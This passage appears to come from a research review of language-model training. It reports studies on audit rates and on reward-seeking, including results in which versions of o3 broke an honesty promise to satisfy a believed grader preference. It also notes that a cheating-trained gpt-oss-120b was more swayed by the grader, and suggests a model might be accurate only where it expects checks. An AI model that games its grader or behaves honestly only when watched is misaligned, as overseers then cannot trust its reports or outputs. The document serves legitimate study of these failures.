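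More checks of the same kind would not have helped. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can tell from the training record which accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if all of them were right. Random audits of the whole answer solved the problem. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and used the results to correct the training updates, 97.2 percent of answers were correct. When they audited a quarter of accepted answers, 95.2 percent were correct.

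These experiments and those of Wang and Li and their colleagues show how the share of answers checked during training affects quality, hacking and correctness. No published study seems to have varied the share of factual claims checked during training and counted what replaced the false ones. The answer to a digit puzzle is either right or wrong, so a model has little opportunity to be vague.

### Siding with the grader

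Training may also produce something closer to deterrence, if a model starts to act on what it believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

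The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version was much more inclined to side with the grader. The tendency to follow the grader also rose over the run when averaged across 14 coding tests, though not equally in all of them. In a separate comparison, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests responded more strongly to the grader's supposed preferences than the ordinary version did. Its behavior shifted by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

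These models had no safety training, so released models may respond less to what they believe the grader rewards. Still, the late version of o3 was mostly honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, as a deterred speaker would be. Such a model could learn to be accurate where it expects a check and careless elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues did not test this, because they changed what the models believed the grader rewarded, not how likely the models thought a check was.
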